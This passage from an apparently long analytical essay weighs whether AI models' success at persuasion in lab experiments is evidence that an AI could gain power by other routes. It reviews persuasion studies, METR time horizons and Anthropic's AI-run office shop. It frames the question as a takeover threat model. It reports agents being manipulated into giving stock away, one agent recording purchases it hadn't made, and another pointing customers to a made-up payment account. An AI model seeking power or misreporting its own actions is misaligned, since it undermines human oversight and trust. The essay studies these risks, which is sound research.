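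Even this design doesn't completely separate knowledge from action. The Bayesian policy uses the exact odds that a congested port will clear in a given week, whereas the models had only a description in words. A model may recognize that the port is congested but lack the information to estimate how long that will last. The test may therefore count some missing knowledge as bad action.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the gap inside a model. They analysed 3,194 decisions by an agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They used small classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate what it encoded about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. They define the belief-action gap as the expected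 value of the best move, given the estimated belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning, even though the classifiers could by then locate the model less precisely. The estimates behind these averages are shaky. The inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess among four moves. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. The model chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that the wall blocked the way.

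Okcu and colleagues also found that the written reasoning strongly influenced the model's choice. When they added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to that move, even in most cases where it had given its first choice a probability above 95 per cent. Their targeted edits to the model's internal activity hardly ever produced the intended move.

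*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the gap was the main source of error for every strong system tested, including one trained to reason. The gap probably has several causes. Depending on the system and the situation, a model failed to combine the facts, followed an irrelevant cue or chose the wrong next sub-goal.

None of these experiments measured persuasion, which might well have a similar gap. A model can correctly identify that a hesitant voter wants someone to listen to her, but still write her a lecture. These results would support the objection only if someone showed that the gap is smaller in persuasion than in managing stock.

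### Practice after pretraining

The main reply to the argument from training text is that developers can try to supply what text leaves out through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. The model then produces its own examples of the activity, along with their circumstances and results, even if nobody has ever written about that activity well. It also gets practice with correction, which Ryle thought a skill requires. Pretraining then has to produce only a model good enough to succeed occasionally, and it matters much less whether the training text contained examples of the activity or descriptions of it.

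Schmied and colleagues' training results partly support this idea. They trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on bandit problems, using the payoffs as rewards. Both models came closer to ideal play, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. In noughts and crosses, training raised the smaller model's average result against an opponent that moved at random from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game. Against an optimal opponent, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing, although it needed a list of the legal moves to play well. But the detailed comparison of calculation and choice came from the 27B model, which had not had this training, so these gains are only indirect evidence that practice closes the gap between the two.

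*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured the gap between judging correctly and acting correctly in models with and without training to reason at length. It tested whether they use an outside tool when a task requires one. In the ordinary version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, judging correctly but acting wrongly was about 43 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the reasoning version, the difference was about 2 points, so the gap nearly disappeared for this simple decision. The reasoning version also writes more before it acts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of extra thinking time.

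Practice at one task may help much less with a very different one. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave a small bandit test to a model trained to read research papers. When the model had worked out the right button, it pressed that button 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for the model it was built from. However, it worked out the right button in only 16.5 per cent of steps, so the improvement was modest and overall performance was still weak.

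In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues trained models on 32,000 recorded games played by the UCB algorithm. The models then did about as well as the algorithm, even when the recordings contained only the moves, without any reasoning. Gemma 2 27B, without this training, could write out the algorithm but mostly failed to follow it. This suggests that models learn a skill better from specimens than from reports, as we would expect if the argument from training text is right. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because nobody trained a matching model on descriptions of UCB alone. In fields where the existing text offers mostly reports, developers could record skilled people or programs at work and train models on the recordings.

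If a model's persuasive skill also comes from practice during post-training, its success in conversation is weak evidence that it could gain power by routes it hasn't practised.

### Which routes allow practice

Schmied and colleagues adjusted their small models 30,000 times, using 128 examples each time, for a total of almost four million examples for a game with a few buttons. Larger models may learn faster, but no developer can found a million companies to see which ones fail. Practice on anything like this scale requires either a computer to run and score the attempts or a very large number of people willing to take part for little pay.

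Hacking suits this kind of training well because a developer can build thousands of practice networks and check automatically whether an attack worked. Trading suits it nearly as well, because past prices can be used to score the model's trades, though they don't react to its orders as a real market would. Stock control is also easy to simulate. In *STOCKTAKE*, any whole number generates a new 26-week world that needs no human labels, so a developer could use the test for training. Simulated shops offer harder versions of the same exercise. But the disruptions at the port and the supplier in *STOCKTAKE* happen regardless of what the model does, whereas a real supplier might raise its prices for a customer who keeps ordering in a panic.

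Persuasion is also fairly easy to practise. An attempt takes minutes, and a questionnaire before and after gives a score. An attempt costs almost nothing if another model plays the listener, but this risks training a system that is good at persuading models rather than people. Persuasion therefore has two advantages over most routes to power, because pretraining supplies examples of it and developers can readily score it. Hacking shares both advantages, since much of it consists of writing code.

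Training a model to build alliances and companies is harder. Models can play alliance games against one another as often as developers like, but a game can't reproduce what tests a partner's loyalty over five years, such as a change of leadership or a better offer from a rival. Developers would have to wait years to observe that, and even then it may be impossible to tell which of many decisions led to the outcome. Some laboratory skills are also hard to teach through text, because even experienced technicians can't fully put them into words.

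However, developers don't have to train a model on a whole route to power at once. Building a company consists largely of smaller jobs, such as negotiating a lease, forecasting cash and drafting contracts, and many of these can be scored. It is less clear whether a model that is good at each part would be good at the whole. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* cites a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, who found that language models often answered every part of a question correctly but got the combined question wrong, and that this gap did not shrink in larger models. Developers had not yet trained those models to reason at length. The gap nearly disappeared in Qwen3's tool use, which is a reason to expect later models to do better, at least where somebody can score the combination as well as the parts.

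## What the chat experiments show about opinions and actions

Experiments on persuasion can test part of this argument, because researchers have varied how they train and instruct a model and measured how much each change helps. Some have also measured whether listeners went on to sign a petition or donate money. Getting someone to do either is a tiny step compared with building a company. If success at changing opinions is weak evidence that a model can get even a signature, it can hardly be strong evidence that the model could gain power by longer routes.

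### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with several universities between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

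A 200-word message from GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, moved opinions by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5. Some of the difference may be because the model could respond to objections, but a conversation also contains more text, and the amount of text had a large effect on persuasion.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used for pretraining. The trend was similar among open models to which the researchers had given identical chat training, so differences in later training don't explain it. The researchers found no reliable trend among the companies' own models, whose later training differed. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold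 increase in computing.

All these models are now old, but comparing them still helps in judging whether a persuasive AI could gain power by other means. A developer can apparently make a model much more persuasive without teaching it more about people in pretraining. A jump in persuasiveness is therefore poor evidence that the model has gained social knowledge it could use elsewhere, since it may only have started arguing at greater length.

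The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Having models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment produced no detectable gain. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two of Meta's open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained much less, about 0.6 points.

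It is surprising that imitation didn't help, because the argument from training text implies that good examples teach a skill well. Perhaps the models had already read so many attempts at persuasion that 9,000 more made no difference. They lacked a record of which attempts worked, and the reward model supplied one. But the reward model had learned what changes opinions in a short political chat, which would not help in deciding which supplier to trust.

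Personalising the arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some cases their age, education, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The models succeeded with arguments that would have worked about as well on anyone, rather than by reading each person's weaknesses, as people often imagine a dangerously persuasive AI would. Their success is therefore less informative about tasks that depend on understanding one particular person, such as keeping a difficult investor's support.

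The instructions made more difference. The researchers compared eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views first both did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise.

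More claims also meant more errors. Fact-checking software, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 per cent under the other strategies to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones. False claims don't seem to have been persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

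Nobody in a nine-minute chat is likely to check 25 claims, so errors have almost no consequences for the model. A bank considering a loan would check them, and so would a politician's staff over months of advice. An AI that has influence because it is usually right, like the politician's adviser in the earlier story, would lose that influence if it got a third of its facts wrong. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, though, since some models in later experiments were more accurate than their human competitors.

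### Fast writers against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported those later experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, since retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held text conversations with either a human or an AI, without knowing which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use information.

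The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited back roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To motivate them, the researchers offered the best performers in these groups prizes of up to £1,000.

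| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

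The last lead comes from comparing the coached debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment. By that comparison, the AI systems led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching appears to have closed about a third of the gap. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. But the debaters themselves improved by one point, which is small enough to be chance. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

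Hackenburg and colleagues then held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners also rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

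But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they ended up making only four or five. They were still as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made more than twice as many. So either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they also persuaded people in other ways.

The advantage of writing more depends on conditions that chat provides and other settings often lack. The two sides took turns, and the human had to compose each message during the conversation. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The listener was also paid to listen. Someone seeking a business loan can spend a month preparing a forty-page proposal, so being able to write 294 words in a second helps much less.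 The loan officer may not want forty pages. She probably wants audited accounts and collateral, which a faster writer is no more able to provide.

Speed is also useful outside chat, for example in programming, reading contracts and answering a thousand customers at once. These experiments paired one persuader with one listener, so they didn't measure the benefit of holding many conversations at the same time. Speed has an advantage specific to chat, because a person reads everything the model writes and more writing persuades them further. By contrast, a model that can produce a hundred business plans in a minute still has to identify which one will work.

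The AI's lead over experts may well be peculiar to chat, but the tie matters as much as the lost lead. After the researchers took away its advantages in speed and length, the AI was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who had chosen the issues, studied them for hours and practised against the AI that beat them. Anyone who thinks AI persuades only by producing a lot of text quickly has to explain that result.

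### From agreeing to signing

A person can agree that banks should stop funding fossil fuels without doing anything about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions, with 14,779 people in the UK. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the treatment of pigs or electoral reform. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

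The researchers counted participants as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these effects were similar to or larger than those in earlier randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing.

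So the AI influenced actions as well as opinions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not generally the ones that gathered the most signatures. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive AI, made by combining five models with three kinds of instructions, and the second tested eight, each with a different strategy. Across the versions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlations should have been higher if changing people's minds is what gets them to sign.

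These correlations rest on only 15 and 8 data points, so they are very uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The experiments could therefore have missed a fairly strong relationship. The second was especially likely to miss one because its strategies had similar effects on signatures, ranging from an extra 16.2 points to an extra 23.7. With about a thousand people per strategy, chance could easily shift an estimate by a point or two and change how the strategies rank.

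Other results make the separation between opinion and action more believable. In the first experiment, the versions from which people said they had learned most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), so the design could detect a very strong relationship even with 15 versions. The correlation between learning and signatures was −0.15. Instructions to give facts about the issue nearly tripled the effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but the effect on signing was about the same, at 12 points compared with 13 for other instructions. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight ways to get signatures, although it still added 16.2 points.

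The approach that changed opinions most in the earlier experiments therefore gave no advantage in getting people to act. The AI was most effective at getting signatures when it could choose freely among all the techniques, such as stirring up emotion, asking for a series of small commitments or helping the person plan when and how to act. But this beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that choosing the right technique matters less for action than getting people into the conversation at all.

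The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. Political scientists call changing people's opinions "persuasion" and getting people who already agree to act on their view "mobilisation". The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions shifted less because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this didn't explain the difference.

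One simple explanation for the pattern is that people sign once their enthusiasm passes some threshold. A conversation could turn a strong opponent of a petition into a mild one, a large change of opinion, and she still wouldn't sign. A longtime supporter may need only a reminder and a link, so he signs with almost no change in his opinion. If so, persuasion could still lead to action in the long run by creating supporters whom a later conversation could mobilise. The experiments measured opinions and signatures in one sitting, so they couldn't detect this.

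Mobilisation is most useful to people who already have supporters, such as a party with a membership list or a charity with lapsed donors. An AI seeking power for itself would start without a following and would have to rely on someone else's. That fits the lever argument, in which a model works through people who already have power, better than it fits the argument that persuasion is a sample of the model's abilities.

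The results support the sample argument only in its loose form, that an AI good at persuading people would probably also be good at getting signatures. All eight strategies in the second experiment were effective at getting signatures, including some that hardly changed opinions. But the experiments didn't find that versions that changed opinions more also collected more signatures, so the most persuasive version couldn't be relied on to collect the most. The loose inference held over one short step, with the AI aiming directly at the action within the same conversation.

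Participants in the first experiment could also click a button up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation, at three pence a click. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about seven pence, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. The effect may have been so small because clicking is tedious. But the AI's instructions were about the petition, so the clicking task mostly measured how much the AI's persuasion carried over to a different request.

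### Money for Save the Children

A fourth experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and experts is the best evidence that AI's persuasive advantage over humans extends to action. The experts were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and then chose how much of the bonus to give to the charity. By the paper's original estimate, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

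The result suggests that AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report. The canvassers were professional fundraisers collecting for a cause they knew, yet the AI persuaded a larger share of people to donate, and its donors gave more.

The donation result is consistent with the petition experiments. Those compared versions of the AI, and the one that changed opinions most had no clear advantage in collecting signatures. The donation experiment compared AI with humans, and Claude had new instructions. Instead of arguing about policy, it explained what a donation achieves for the charity, a strategy that had worked in the petition experiments. Information can apparently move people to act when it is about the action itself. The researchers had to change the strategy to suit the task, which is a reason not to treat success at changing opinions as proof of success at fundraising.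 But the change was easy, and a capable agent might make it without help.

Nobody knows whether volume explains this lead as well. The researchers didn't run a slowed-down version of the AI in the donation experiment, so the comparison can't separate its skill at asking for money from how fast and how much it wrote. Donors' accounts don't settle this either. People rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging a gift that the researchers asked about, including the six it had no instructions to use. It might have been better at all seven, or people who liked their conversation might have rated it highly on everything.

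The experiment also took away much of what canvassers normally rely on, including their voice, their face and the awkwardness of walking away from someone on the doorstep. They had to type, and the most they could raise from each person was £1 that the person had just received, whereas their earlier donors had given about £36 each on average. Hackenburg and colleagues note that face-to-face persuasion might produce different results, though they also cite research that found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages.

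In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants back. The policy conversations had typically taken place ten months earlier in the first two experiments and five months earlier in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The humans' influence had also faded substantially. These follow-ups weren't part of the original plan, but they fit an earlier result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

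How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A single well-timed conversation could be enough to win a donation or a vote, since the charity keeps the money after the donor loses interest and the vote counts even if the voter regrets it the next day. An AI that needed the same people to pay, work or keep a secret for a year would have to keep talking to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

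### Paid attention, small stakes and strangers

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the persuasive conversation. As earlier sections described, it is otherwise hard to get people to talk politics with a chatbot, and a covert campaign achieved little when the subject rarely came up. To recruit participants for that campaign, Velez and colleagues emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in three American states, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Most people ignore emails from strangers, and a popular chatbot already has an audience, but its users mostly come for help with things other than politics.

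Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. Tadepalli describes persuasion as a "fuzzy" task, one where success is hard to score, and as a rare case where researchers can compare test results with real-world results. If skill at persuasion in tests doesn't carry over to the real world, Tadepalli reasons, that should affect what people expect of AI in other fuzzy tasks, such as research.

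This argument has the same weakness as the sample argument, though it predicts AI weakness from persuasion's failure outside the laboratory rather than AI power from its success inside. If AI persuasion has had little visible effect because most people won't sit through a long political conversation, that is very weak evidence about AI research, which doesn't need an audience. Anyone who thinks chat is too unusual to support predictions of AI power should be equally careful about using its failures to predict AI weakness. The absence of visible effects is also weak evidence that persuasion has failed, since a successful covert campaign would be designed to escape notice, and it is difficult to tell what shifted an election by a point.

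Other writers reach a similar view of current AI with less confidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models have become very good at changing minds but thinks turning this into real influence may be harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI's advantage extends outside the lab but says it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems are. This is partly because Linch uses "persuasion" to include building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and even inventing new ideologies, and a ten-minute conversation about pensions tests very little of that.

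The actions in these experiments also required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is an even smaller sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues say that further research is needed on more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated. No participant had to risk a job or a large sum of money, or rely on other people doing their part. People usually take longer over decisions like those and ask for advice, which gives the persuader's errors time to emerge and rivals a chance to reply.

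Finally, the participants were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective, so an AI that beats a champion debater may still be less persuasive than the listener's sister. Familiarity could also help an AI, as in the story of the politician's adviser, because some people now use the same chatbot every day for years.

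## Long chains of action and the acquisition of resources

Signing a petition takes one decision by one person, a few minutes after the model's request, whereas running a profitable shop takes thousands of acts over many months, and a mistake in one can spoil others. The objection relies heavily on this difference. A simple calculation suggests how much the number of steps should matter, and the shops that AI agents have run since 2025 can help test whether it does.

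### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose that a plan has n steps, that a model completes each one with probability p, and that success at one step makes no difference to success at the next. The chance of completing them all is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

A model that succeeds nine times in ten at a single step will complete a plan of 20 such steps with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. So even if every step were as easy for the model as persuading someone in a chat, it would still fail at most long plans.

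The model is much more likely to complete all 20 steps if it can correct itself. If it still errs on 10 per cent of steps but notices and repairs 80 per cent of those errors, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.98, and all 20 succeed with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

The same formula gives the plan length that a model would complete half the time, ln 0.5 / ln p. This is between six and seven steps at p = 0.9, about 34 at 0.98 and about 69 at 0.99. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of plan a model can manage. A model that is very bad at long plans may therefore need only a modest improvement to become fairly good at them, so the failures of today's models are weak evidence of how next year's will perform.

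An agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. A program that crashes usually produces an error message at once, but a shopkeeper who prices something below cost may not discover the loss until she does the accounts. Chat involves few steps and gives quick feedback, and either could explain why models do well at it.

The formula can underestimate or overestimate success because real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets every step right in nine businesses out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. Its average success per step is 0.9, but it completes 90 per cent of its 20-step plans instead of 12 per cent. One error can also cause others. If a stock record wrongly shows that forty cans of cola have arrived, the model may promise them to customers, skip the next order and then have to give refunds.

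The formula also assumes that every step is essential, but few steps in a business are. Profit is a sum, so stocking a box of crisps that nobody wants reduces it by only a few dollars. Missing the rent or sending customers' payments to the wrong account is far more serious. A shop can survive hundreds of small errors, so pⁿ applies only to the steps that must go right.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

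The best evidence that models can now complete long chains of action comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs, and defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people took.

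GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on tasks that mostly involve software. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the November update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

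METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A model that can do this must be catching many of its own errors. So length alone no longer stops AI where it can check its results, and the objection can't rest only on the number of steps.

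A statistical re-analysis supports the view that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. If errors simply accumulated with time, the 30-minute tasks should have been clearly harder.

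The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for managing a bank account. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. This figure is calculated because METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, which would require many more tasks, though it expects them to grow along a similar trend. METR also found that successes and failures cluster by task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take between 90 minutes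 and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like that may do one kind of work reliably for months but never succeed at another.

The more important limit is that METR gives the model a self-contained problem with a clear definition of success, and a computer can usually score the answer. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the overall quality of their work instead of only on automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that the November update also included some tasks that call for judgment. METR staff didn't find any of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

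Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from a general index of AI ability, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, given its size.

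Running a shop falls between the two kinds of task. Anyone can check the profit, but it arrives late and doesn't show which of many decisions was wrong.

### A shop that customers could talk round

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an early attempt. It let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Under the name Claudius, the model chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The model had starting money, a web search tool, a place to keep notes and an instruction to make a profit.

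The model lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. The shop's value fell most steeply after employees developed a craze for tungsten cubes. The model quoted prices without looking up the cost, bought a large number of cubes and sold them at a loss.

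The model also lost money through its conversations with employees, who talked it into handing out discount codes and then into lowering prices it had already quoted to people without one. It gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount in a shop where 99 per cent of the customers were staff, the model called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again, a clear example of the knowing-doing gap described earlier.

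Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree to requests. The persuasion experiments couldn't show how easily a model gives in, because the model was always the persuader. A trader must also resist persuasion, since other people will want its money or goods. A model that wins arguments about the pension age may still give away its stock to customers who ask for it. This supports the objection's third premise, that success on other routes depends on conditions that chat doesn't test.

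The shop improved considerably in its second phase, which Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added a customer database, a web browser, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic counts among the most useful changes a simple procedure requiring the model to look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting for it. The model then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. In terms of the earlier formula, the procedure caught errors before they did any harm, without any special training in shopkeeping.

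A second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The agent approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. Anthropic points out that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A checker can correct 80 per cent of errors only if it can detect them, and a copy of the model that made the errors may be poorly suited to detecting them.

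The improved shop remained easy to fool. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive agent. The shopkeeper confused naming the agent with choosing a boss and announced that an employee called Mihir now ran the business, so the people overseeing the project had to step in. Another time, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals.

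Anthropic also invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it. Anthropic admits that its own staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement in its offices. The later profits are good evidence that the model could trade with people acting in good faith, but not that it could hold on to money when people were trying to take it.

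Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is more positive about the office machine and doubts that humans could now do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Before a conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested another of the company's agents, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for attendees. One journalist forged a letter on hotel notepaper to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it.

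That is encouraging, but most of the requests Vendo refused were for things like firearms and marijuana. Claudius had also refused harmful requests during its loss-making first month, when it was giving away tungsten, so we can't infer much from Vendo's refusals about how it handles discounts. Vendo's difficulty was keeping up with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

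### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also built a simulated business, Vending-Bench 2, which lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the year-end account balance, averaged over five runs per model.

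In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models that month, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235.

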